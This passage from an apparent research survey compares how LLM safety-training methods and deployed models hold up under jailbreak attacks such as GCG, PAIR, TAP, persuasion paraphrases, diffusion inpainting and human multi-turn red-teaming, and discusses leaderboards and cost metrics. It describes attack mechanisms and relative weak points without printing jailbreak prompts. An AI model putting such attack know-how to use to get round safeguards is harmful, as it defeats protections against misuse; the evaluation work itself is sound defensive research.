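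Qi and colleagues suggest that developers should make narrower claims and test them thoroughly. They compare this to ratings for home safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. This is useful to a buyer even though the same expert could open the safe with more time. Users of open models rarely have anything comparable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release.

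## Head-to-head comparisons under the same attacks

The fairest way to rank training methods is to run the same attacks on all of them, with the same goals, budget and judge. Most of the tests described so far didn't do this, often because the researchers wanted to know whether one defence held up rather than which of several was best. In the few studies that ran the same attacks on several trained models, many pairs of models swapped ranks from one attack to another, even when the attacker knew no more about either model.

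### Counting what an attack costs

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared ten open models and measured the computation each attack used. They object that an ordinary success rate treats a model that complies at once the same as one that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. They count floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL FLOPs. The total for an attack also includes the computation for the judge, any attacker model and any gradients.

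The comparison used three attacks on 200 HarmBench goals, with at most ten steps per goal. The template attack picks at random from eight prewritten prompts that disguise the request. PAIR has another model rewrite the request after each refusal. GCG, a gradient search, tests 128 candidate suffixes at every step, so each step takes far more compute than a step of the other two attacks.

After λ steps, let R(λ) be the share of goals on which the attack has succeeded, and C(λ) the average number of FLOPs spent per goal. Plotting R against C gives a cost curve, which they summarise with two measures:

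C₅₀ = the smallest C(λ) at which R(λ) reaches 50 percent

AE = (area under the curve of R against C) / C(10)

C₅₀ is infinite if the attack never reaches a 50% success rate. By this formula, AE (average efficiency) is the average success rate over the attacker's range of computation, but the published values are in success per trillion FLOPs, so they seem to include a further division by computation. C₅₀ is easier to interpret. For example, all three attacks eventually succeeded on every goal against the base version of the Tulu 3 model, but GCG needed 6.4 times as much computation as the templates to succeed on half of them.

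### The Qwen3 reversal

The table gives success rates after ten steps for two families of models. The last column is for an attacker who picks the most effective single attack for each model.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates | Best single attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% | 98% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| Tulu 3, supervised | 31% | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| Tulu 3, preference-trained | 52% | 75% | 67% | 75% |
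| Tulu 3, reinforcement-trained | 54% | 79% | 90% | 90% |

SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety reinforcement learning. GCG succeeded against it almost twice as often as against plain Qwen3-4B, while PAIR succeeded less often and the templates about equally often.

An attacker with the model's weights can run GCG, PAIR and the templates, while one limited to text can run only the last two. The attacker with the weights would have good reason to use PAIR or the templates against plain Qwen3-4B, where GCG works badly, so greater access doesn't reverse the ranking. An attacker who is free to choose succeeds 98 percent of the time against plain Qwen3-4B and 83 percent against SafeRL, so on these figures the safety training helped. Templates take the least compute to succeed on half the goals against either model, and they need slightly more against SafeRL (24.5 trillion FLOPs,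 compared with 21.2 trillion).

The GCG search also ran for only ten steps, which test 1,280 candidate suffixes, while the usual 500-step run tests about 256,000. The figures of 36 and 67 percent therefore show which model fails sooner, and a search of normal length could close or reverse the gap.

SafeRL's overall win depends on PAIR, and the PAIR figures are doubtful. The judge saw the rewritten request but not the original goal, so an attack could count as a success even after drifting from that goal. In one of the paper's examples, a request for help with undetected piracy gradually became one for a guide to sharing open-source software, and the judge marked the answer as unsafe. Without PAIR, SafeRL and plain Qwen3-4B are roughly tied. The best single attack succeeds 86 percent of the time against plain Qwen3-4B and 83 percent against SafeRL. When Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated the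 experiment on JailbreakBench, the figures were 83 and 84 percent.

The ranking under PAIR also depended on how much computation the attacker used. Plain Qwen3-4B was safer than SafeRL at low levels, but SafeRL overtook it as the attacker used more.

Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that SafeRL did badly against GCG because its training covered attacks in natural language but not the odd strings that gradient search produces. This would explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model so much easier to break. SafeRL's benefits also varied by type of harm. The templates' C₅₀ against SafeRL was about five times as high for harassment as for cybercrime, and by the AE measure, attacks on cybercrime goals were more efficient against SafeRL than against the original model.

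### Tulu 3, where the order holds

Tulu 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model was most robust to all three attacks after supervised fine-tuning and least robust after reinforcement learning. The order was the same on JailbreakBench, except that GCG succeeded equally often against the last two versions.

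Those two versions are also nearly tied under GCG on HarmBench, at 52 and 54 percent, but they are 23 points apart under template attacks. A developer who tested only with gradient search would have missed most of the damage from the last stage of training.

In their study of SIRL, Shen and colleagues found supervised fine-tuning to be the weakest method. This needn't conflict with the Tulu 3 ranking, because Shen and colleagues trained a separate model with each method to make it safer, whereas Tulu 3's stages built on one another and also had other purposes. A developer can therefore use the Tulu 3 ranking to decide which version to release, but not to judge which method is best at teaching refusal.

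Nine of the ten models in this study faced all three attacks. Of the 36 pairs these models form, only six change order between GCG and PAIR, and five of those six include plain Qwen3-4B.

### Adversarial training methods on the same 40 goals

*MIXAT* (2025) compares more training methods under more attacks, and introduces a method of its own. MixAT (mixed adversarial training) builds on CAT, which trains a model against changes to a request's embeddings. It first rewrites some of the requests in real words and then changes the embeddings of the rewritten versions. In the notation used earlier for adversarial training, the changes available to the attacker during training are

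T(x) = { x′ + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of x, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

The paraphrases come from PAP, an attack that rewords a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. By default, about half the training batches use paraphrases and the rest use the original requests, with embedding changes added to both. In the paraphrased batches, the search for a damaging embedding change can start from a rewording that may already work as an attack. When the Zephyr model was trained on paraphrases and embedding changes separately, at least one attack succeeded on 9 of 40 goals, compared with 6 for MixAT.

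The comparison used seven attacks on 40 HarmBench goals, counting the plain request as an attack. The table shows how many goals each attack succeeded on, and its last column gives the worst-case result, labeled the "at least one" rate in the paper. LAT is latent adversarial training, and its two versions differ in how training preserves ordinary abilities. PAP-AT trains on the paraphrases alone.

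| Model | Plain | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | GCG | Templates | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, R2D2 | 3 | 26 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 18 | 31 |
| Zephyr, CAT (released) | 1 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 28 |
| Zephyr, CAT (retrained) | 0 | 10 | 11 | 22 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 27 |
| Zephyr, LAT (KL) | 4 | 25 | 34 | 34 | 15 | 18 | 32 | 39 |
| Zephyr, LAT (SFT) | 2 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 21 |
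| Zephyr, PAP-AT | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 22 | 23 | 31 |
| Zephyr, MixAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Llama 3, CAT (retrained) | 0 | 12 | 19 | 28 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 33 |
| Llama 3, LAT (released) | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| Llama 3, MixAT | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

The next table shows which method did better in each pair, using the released CAT and the SFT version of LAT for Zephyr. It leaves out attacks where the two methods tied.

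| Pair (A vs B) | A better under | B better under | Better in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr: R2D2 vs CAT | TAP, PAIR, GCG | Plain, PAP, AutoDAN, templates | CAT |
| Zephyr: R2D2 vs LAT | TAP, PAIR, GCG | Plain, PAP, AutoDAN, templates | LAT |
| Zephyr: R2D2 vs MixAT | GCG | All others | MixAT |
| Zephyr: CAT vs LAT | Plain, GCG, templates | PAP, TAP, PAIR | LAT |
| Zephyr: CAT vs MixAT | GCG | Plain, PAP, TAP, PAIR, AutoDAN | MixAT |
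| Zephyr: LAT vs MixAT | None | All | MixAT |
| Llama 3: CAT vs LAT | Plain, templates | PAP, TAP, PAIR, GCG | LAT |
| Llama 3: CAT vs MixAT | GCG | PAP, TAP, PAIR, templates | MixAT |
| Llama 3: LAT vs MixAT | GCG | Plain, PAP, TAP, PAIR, templates | MixAT |

Every pair of these four methods changes order under some attack on at least one of the base models. The order of the other Zephyr models also depends on the attack. The retrained CAT does better than MixAT only under templates, by two goals. PAP-AT changes order with every method except MixAT. The KL version of LAT is the most consistent, because it ranks below CAT and MixAT under every attack and above R2D2 only under PAP, by one goal.

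On Zephyr, R2D2 would rank first in a test that used only GCG, which succeeded against it on none of the 40 goals. R2D2 trains on GCG suffixes and PAP-AT trains on paraphrases, and each does well against the attack it trained on but badly against the other's. GCG succeeded on 22 goals against PAP-AT, while PAP succeeded on 26 against R2D2 and 1 against PAP-AT. In the worst case, attacks succeed on 31 goals against both R2D2 and PAP-AT, more than against either version of CAT.

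The worst-case rate can also reverse a ranking that holds under nearly every individual attack. The retrained CAT did better than the SFT version of LAT under six of the seven attacks. It did worse only under PAIR, but by so much that its worst-case result was also worse, with 27 goals compared with 21 for LAT. The worst-case rate can only rise as testers add attacks, so rates from studies with different sets of attacks aren't comparable.

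Some of these wins came with a large loss of usefulness. The SFT version of LAT scored 23 percent on a general knowledge test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing, so its low attack success rates may mostly reflect a broken model. MixAT's developers say they found LAT hard to tune, and the LAT model they trained on Llama 3 was much weaker than the released one. Attacks achieved 10 goals against MixAT and 16 against the released LAT model, but MixAT also complied with fewer harmless requests, 40 percent compared with 64 percent for LAT.

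### What happens when the attacks or goals change slightly

Some of the reversals in the table might disappear if the attacks were rerun. When MixAT's developers attacked the released CAT model three times with new random choices, PAIR succeeded on 17, 7 and 2 goals. R2D2's figure of 3 is better than the first two results but worse than the third. CAT's worst-case figure varied from 16 to 28 goals, so its ranking against LAT is uncertain, though all three results were better than R2D2's 31.

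R2D2's lead over CAT under PAIR and TAP also depends on which harmful requests are tested. On 40 harmful requests from a different test set, XSTest, PAIR succeeded 35 times against R2D2 and never against the released CAT, while TAP succeeded 25 times against R2D2 and 9 times against CAT. *MIXAT* describes the general trends on the two sets as similar, but the order of R2D2 and CAT is reversed under both attacks.

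One comparison varies what the attacker learns from the target. When the attacker built TAP prompts on undefended Zephyr and sent them unchanged to the defended models, they succeeded on 10 goals against R2D2 and 3 against the retrained CAT. When the attacker ran TAP directly on each model and could learn from its replies, it succeeded on 6 goals against R2D2 and 11 against CAT, which reverses the ranking. But the direct search on R2D2 did worse than prompts made for another model, so it missed prompts that work. An attacker who tried both methods would succeed on at least 10 goals against R2D2 and 11 against CAT, which is effectively a tie.

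### Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025), researchers at the Technical University of Munich tested circuit breakers, which *MIXAT* doesn't test. They ran six attacks on three hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, with these success rates in percent.

| Attack | LAT | Circuit breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 | 8 | 1 |
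| PGD | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| AutoDAN | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| PAIR | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| Best-of-N | 6 | 77 | 2 |
| Inpainting | 98 | 100 | 88 |

(PGD is another gradient attack. Best-of-N makes many small random changes to the request and tries each version.)

Circuit breakers do better than LAT under GCG and PAIR but far worse under best-of-N, which needs no gradients and no knowledge of the defence. Across the first five attacks, the highest success rate is 20 percent against LAT and 77 percent against circuit breakers. Adding inpainting reduces LAT's lead on this measure to two percentage points.

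Inpainting uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document. The researchers fixed the start of a harmful answer and had this model fill in a request that would plausibly come before it. They sent the resulting requests unchanged to every target, so the attack used no information about the target. It still beat GCG, which had full access to the target. This is further evidence that gradient searches on text miss inputs that work.

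The attack draws many such requests for each goal. If each has an independent chance α of working on a particular model, then the chance that at least one of N works is

1 − (1 − α)^N

Suppose each independent request has a 1 percent chance of succeeding against one model and a 5 percent chance against another. With 20 requests, the attack succeeds 18 percent of the time on the more robust model and 64 percent on the other. With 500 requests, it succeeds more than 99 percent of the time on both. Two training methods with attack success rates near 100 percent may therefore differ in how many attempts an attacker needs.

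Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* for why simple attacks get past adversarially trained models. Adversarial training searches hard for the worst change near each training example, but the examples cover only a small part of what people might write. A model can therefore resist an optimised string and still comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense. Their method, DAT, applies CAT's embedding changes to requests generated by a diffusion model. They report that it makes models substantially more robust than earlier methods do. For a fair comparison, they gave all the trained models the same number of weight updates and tuned the settings on CAT, not on DAT.

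The success rates in this table and the *MIXAT* table shouldn't be combined, because tests that use an attack of the same name can still differ. GCG succeeded on none of 40 goals against the released LAT model in *MIXAT*, but 20 percent of the time here against what appears to be the same model.

Uneven results are also common in larger comparisons. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports results for 30 attacks on ten models, all run with the same software and judge. Success rates varied greatly between attacks, even against the newer and stronger models, and some models that resisted most attacks were very vulnerable to a few. GPT-3.5-Turbo was an exception, since every attack succeeded against it at least half the time.

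### Whether resistance to tampering predicts resistance to prompts

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines whether changing a model's weights or internal activations can reveal how it will respond to new prompts. If so, testers wouldn't need to run every attack. The main experiment concerned unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge, in this case biology knowledge with dangerous uses.

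They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and saved eight versions of each from different points in training. Adding one published model brought the total to 65. They then tried to recover the unlearned knowledge with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions after the most successful attack of each kind, for the best version of each method. Random guessing scores 25 percent, and the original model scored 70 percent without any attack.

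| Unlearning method | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 27% | 67% |
| Circuit breakers | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 29% | 36% |
| RepNoise | 30% | 65% |
| PB&J | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 38% | 71% |
| RMU with LAT | 39% | 64% |

A method's rank under prompts barely predicts its rank under tampering. The rank correlation between the two orders in this table is about −0.2, where 1 would mean the orders are the same and 0 would mean they are unrelated. GradDiff resists prompts best but is second worst under tampering. The correlation is still about −0.2 without GradDiff and TAR, which had lost much of their ability to write fluently. A lab that chose RMU over circuit breakers for its better resistance to tampering would get a model that is slightly less resistant to prompts.

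Che and colleagues found that the success of some tampering attacks predicts the success of prompt attacks across all 65 models. These were mostly milder attacks, such as changing embeddings, removing the least important weights, and fine-tuning on unrelated text. But the 65 models include eight stages of each method, and the researchers acknowledge that the data points aren't independent. Part of the correlation may reflect how far the unlearning had progressed, which matters little to someone choosing between finished models.

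Fine-tuning on biology papers was more useful as a warning than for ranking methods. The better of two such attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a private attack, hidden from the researchers working on the defences, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. These results give some reason to expect that a model that resists fine-tuning will also resist prompts, but every method that kept the model useful lost more than 30 points of protection within 16 training steps.

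There is less evidence for refusal training. Che and colleagues tested nine existing versions of Llama 3, and fine-tuning attacks again tended to succeed more often than prompt attacks. With so few models, they found no clear correlation between the results of tampering attacks and those of prompt attacks.

### Cheap tests as a guide to expensive ones

Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, got much better predictions from a much simpler test. They attacked 33 open models with six methods, including GCG, PAIR and human-written templates. These methods produced 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if any of those prompts worked. They then checked how well three tests that need little compute predicted the resulting ranking of the models. One test sent the plain request, another supplied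 the opening words of a compliant reply, and the third changed the embeddings.

Across model families, the plain request's ranking matched that of the full set of attacks most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two. It also took about one second per request on a single processor, while the full set took 29 minutes. Plain requests were a good guide to which of two models was more vulnerable, but a poor guide to how vulnerable either was, because they usually succeeded less than 5 percent of the time.

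Beyer and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that the two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For plain requests it was 0.83, so about one pair in twelve was in the wrong order, ignoring ties. Many of the pairs were easy to order because the models ranged from very weak to fairly robust. The error rate is probably higher for a buyer comparing two good methods, which are harder to order.

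With fewer than 50 plain requests, a robust model may well refuse them all, and its measured rate of zero then gives little information about its rank. Embedding attacks ranked models better with that few requests. The six attacks in the full set were standard methods, not redesigned for a particular defence, so the result doesn't show that plain requests can predict the outcome of an adaptive attack.

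Lightweight tests can save a lot of computation during development. Beyer and colleagues found that such tests tracked robustness well as circuit-breaker training progressed, and Hu and colleagues used similar tests to decide which of their models to evaluate fully.

In the *MIXAT* results, the rank correlation between the success rate of plain requests and the worst-case rate is 0.80 across the seven trained Zephyr models, although there were only 40 goals. But MixAT and the retrained CAT both refused all 40 plain requests, so they rank equal on that test, while the full set of attacks succeeded on 6 goals against MixAT and 27 against CAT.

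## Human testers and public rankings of deployed models

The head-to-head comparisons so far used automated attacks, mostly on small open models. People can change tactics in the middle of a conversation, and they did very well in Nasr and colleagues' competition, although its results could not be used to rank the defences. An earlier study used both human testers and automated attacks on the same trained models. Several organisations now rank commercial models, but they score the whole product, so it is hard to tell what the safety training contributed.

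### Human testers against four trained defences

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced testers attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. One used circuit breakers and another used latent adversarial training. The third used DERTA, which trains a model to refuse even after it has begun to comply. The fourth, Cygnet, is a closed model from the security company Gray Swan that also uses circuit breaking.

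The testers worked through a chat interface, with no access to weights or output probabilities, and each had 30 minutes per goal. Up to three testers independently tried each of 240 HarmBench goals. A success counted only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both accepted it. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on the three open defences and reported the worst-case rate.

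| Defence | Automated attacks, combined | Human testers | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet | 0.0% (developers' own tests) | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

The three open defences rank in the same order under automated and human attack, but the gaps between them change a lot. Under automated attack, circuit breakers lead latent adversarial training by four goals out of 240, which is practically a tie. Under human attack, they lead by 57. DERTA trails latent adversarial training by 58 points under automated attack and by about 12 under human attack. The automated attacks identified the weakest method but barely showed the large difference between the other two.

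Cygnet and circuit breakers swap places, but this is weak evidence of a reversal. Cygnet's figure of zero comes from its developers' tests, which may have used a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Li and colleagues advise against comparing the two Cygnet figures directly.

Some of the circuit breakers' lead may also come from damage to ordinary conversation. Testers reported that certain words made the model produce gibberish, that the conversation couldn't recover, and that even general questions about medicine could trigger this. The comparison is also uncertain because different people tested different defences, and a tactic that some testers relied on against Cygnet hardly worked on latent adversarial training.

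Ranking by average time would give yet another order, with latent adversarial training first. But the averages include only successful attacks, so a model that resists every attack on the hard goals can have a short average time because only the easy goals count toward it.

The human testers could use several turns of conversation, while every automated attack had to succeed in a single turn. About 92 percent of the humans' successes took more than one turn, so their advantage wasn't purely a matter of skill. An automated attack that could also use several turns might have closed part of the gap.

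### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Human testing on that scale is expensive, and FAR.AI's leaderboard uses much less of it. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke jailbreaks down into 67 fixed techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than a hundred million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by one experienced tester.

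The test goals covered five domains of threats (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber), with 72 goals in each. Timm and colleagues call a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75 percent of the goals in a domain. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight goals per domain, then on 24 others, and dropped it if it failed on more than half at either stage.

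| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The cost is roughly the price of testing one combination divided by the share that work, corrected for duplicates. On Grok, 63 of 1,000 tries succeeded, or about one in 16. The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

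Finding nothing in 1,000 random tries suggests that fewer than about 0.3 percent of combinations work, but out of a hundred million combinations, that could still be almost 300,000. The automated judges also missed about 24 percent of the successful responses in a sample labelled by people. FAR.AI therefore warns in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that finding no universal jailbreak in this test does not certify a model as secure.

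FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the ranking. Under the standard, developers should deploy good current defences, so that no known or easily found combination of these techniques reliably gets help with the listed threats. Failing the standard is much more informative than passing it, because other companies already stop the same attacks.

### What the 0.93 correlation measures

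Timm and colleagues also asked whether the expert's combinations exposed different weaknesses from the random ones. They took the ten pairings of Grok and Gemini with the five domains and ranked them by success rate, once for each set of attacks. They then compared the two lists with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Here d is the difference between a pairing's positions in the two lists, and n is the number of pairings. The result was 0.93. With ten pairings, the squared differences add up to about 12, compared with 330 for a complete reversal. The expert's attacks worked far more often than the random ones, but the two lists ranked the pairings in nearly the same order. A company could therefore reasonably use random search to find out which of its domains is weakest.

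An adaptive attacker could still find different weak points. Both sets draw on the same 67 techniques. The expert fixed all 500 combinations without tailoring them to any model, and no attack in either set adapts to the target's replies beyond sending a scripted follow-up. The correlation also leaves out Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that the leaderboard can't separate.

The standard excludes what Timm and colleagues call dynamic attacks, which search for a working prompt against the live model, because running them at this scale would cost too much. They add that such attacks can be especially effective on the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced one of the excluded attacks, an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks even for the best defended systems. It is not known whether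 Fable 5 or Sol would do better against it.

GPT-5.5, an older model that Timm and colleagues also tested, shows how much a fixed test can miss. They found no universal jailbreak for it in either set, but AISI's experts found one for cyber misuse. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team took about six hours to break the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot, apparently the same model. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards before FAR.AI ran its test about a month after that report, since AISI passes its findings to the companies.

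Counts can also differ because success is defined differently. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, written for the bug-bounty company 0DIN, Hall (2026) counts 91 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model. These results needn't conflict, because a jailbreak can work on some requests without working on 75 percent of those in a domain. Hall's figure for Fable 5 is a minimum, since Anthropic suspended access during testing.

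The broad order seems fairly stable against attacks of this kind. In August, the security company F5 (2026) also ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last.

### Adaptive and static attacks on Claude models

Averages over thousands of requests can reveal weaknesses that a search for universal jailbreaks misses. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests. Franco released the study in June 2026 and later added a newer model, Fable 5.1.

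The study used TAP and PAIR, which adapt to the target's replies. It also used the persuasion attack PAP, which had one try and no feedback in this study, and a fixed set of six well-known disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The last two rows of the table exclude attempts that got an empty reply.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
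|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (incomplete) | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
| PAP | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| TAP, empty replies excluded | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| PAP, empty replies excluded | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 under every attack, so their ranking is the same for static and adaptive attacks. But a developer who tried only the static disguises would have thought both models almost unbreakable. Franco counted each disguise as a separate attempt, which makes the static success rates slightly lower than if they were counted per request. Even if every success came from a different request, the static attacks would have worked on 1.0 percent of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2 percent to Fable 5, far below TAP's rates.

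TAP and PAIR are adaptive only in the looser sense, since nobody redesigned them for Claude. A more specialised attacker would probably do better.

### Refusing more often and being harder to break

Fable 5 returned an empty reply, which can't be harmful, to 44 percent of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 9 percent for Opus 4.8. When Franco excluded these attempts, Fable 5's lead under TAP shrank from 3.5 points to 0.4, but its lead under PAP remained large in relative terms. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against adaptive search comes mostly from declining to engage, while its advantage against persuasion reflects genuine robustness.

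This distinction is useful, but the adjustment is rough. It excludes empty replies but keeps written refusals. If Opus tends to refuse in a sentence and Fable 5 tends to return nothing, the adjustment penalises Fable 5 for a difference in form. The attempts that Fable 5 answered may also have been milder than the ones it didn't. An empty reply also prevents misuse, so the unadjusted rates are the better guide to risk.

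The comparison with Fable 5.1 is less certain because the ranking depends on how many of the five judges must count an attack as a success. Across TAP and PAP, the same attacks work slightly more often on Opus 4.8 than on Fable 5.1 if one judge is enough (10.4 versus 9.9 percent), but about three times as often on Fable 5.1 if all five must agree (4.1 versus 1.4 percent). Franco also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which could account for some of its higher rates. Anthropic's own tests point in a similar direction, though, since the related model Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

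Which model resists attacks better also depends on the type of harm. TAP attacks seeking cybersecurity help succeeded 11.4 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.6 percent against Fable 5, but Fable 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 in three of the ten harm categories.

### Hours of expert work

AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, and it has found one for every system it has tested. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts broke the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes and the second's in just over seven hours.

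Part of that difference depends on what was already public. The experts broke the first system with a known vulnerability but had to invent an attack for the second. If someone published the new attack, others might also break the second system in minutes until its developer fixed the problem. The second system's longer time is good evidence that casual attackers would struggle at first, but weaker evidence about how long the protection would last.

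A single time per model also hides large differences between types of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the leader of AISI's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. A company that concentrated on biology could therefore rank first in a biological test and much lower in another.

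Davies calls time a rough metric. It depends on the testers' skill and on their tools, which keep improving. The New York Times describes AISI's experts using custom software to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts, so an hour of expert work can now include a lot of automated search. This makes times from different years hard to compare, and a model that lasts as long as last year's did may be more robust.

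### Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis

Two later rankings include newer models. As of early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan collects its attacks from public competitions, where participants try to break models without knowing which ones they are. Participants adapt their attacks to the models in the competition, but a model released afterward faces prompts that people developed on its predecessors or rivals, which is closer to a transfer test. Gray Swan keeps the test prompts private.

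The competitions themselves measure live attackers. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8 percent of the messages succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 percent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 230 attempts against Terra for an even chance of at least one success, and about six against Nemotron. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures, and only about a quarter of the participants had any success. These rates describe the typical participant much better than the most skilled one.

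Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December. It combines four public tests with a new one that uses common adversarial techniques, and Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated techniques later. The index therefore assumes an attacker of modest skill. Its score also rewards models for answering harmless requests, so a model can't come first by refusing everything. This makes sense for a buyer, but it means a model can rank above another by being more helpful, even if it is no harder to jailbreak.

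### Why these rankings cannot credit a training method

Companies usually deploy closed models as part of a larger system. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with separate classifiers that detect and block dangerous cyber uses. According to SecurityWeek, the company says its strongest protections work independently of the model, so an attacker who overcomes the model's refusals has not disabled them.

For a given attack a, the success rate against such a system is

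s(a) = m(a) × q(a)

Here m(a) is the probability that the model produces a harmful answer, and q(a) is the probability that the filters then let the exchange through. Suppose an attack makes model A produce a harmful answer 40 percent of the time, but A's filters miss only 2 percent of those answers, so the attack succeeds 0.8 percent of the time. Model B produces a harmful answer only 10 percent of the time, but its filters miss half of those answers, so the attack succeeds 5 percent of the time. A public ranking would put A first, although B's training prevented more harmful answers.

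Fable 5's low success rate on cybersecurity requests could come from its training, the cyber classifiers, or both, and so could its empty replies. Franco's figures don't show which. It can also be difficult to tell which model produced an output. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined one researcher's supposed Fable 5 jailbreaks and found that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs.

The interface also affects the measured attack success rate, even when the trained model is the same. Cygnet's chat website ends a conversation when the circuit breaker triggers, but its programming interface allowed users to continue. Li and colleagues found a success rate of 70.4 percent when they counted only successes that came before the breaker triggered, and 77.5 percent when they included those that came afterwards.

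AISI's figures for progress over time have the same limitation. AISI credits the improvement to better safety training, added monitoring, and faster discovery and repair of jailbreaks. It found that general capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness between models. Deliberate investment in safeguards is therefore a likely cause of the longer times, but the figures don't show which investment mattered most.

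Companies can test the model separately from its filters. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5 percent. Sol is one of the two models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, so its filters may have stopped many attacks that its training did not. The filters may not explain the whole difference between Sol's two results, because the tests used different attacks and a model can fail on 41 percent of requests without any single technique reaching FAR.AI's 75 percent threshold.

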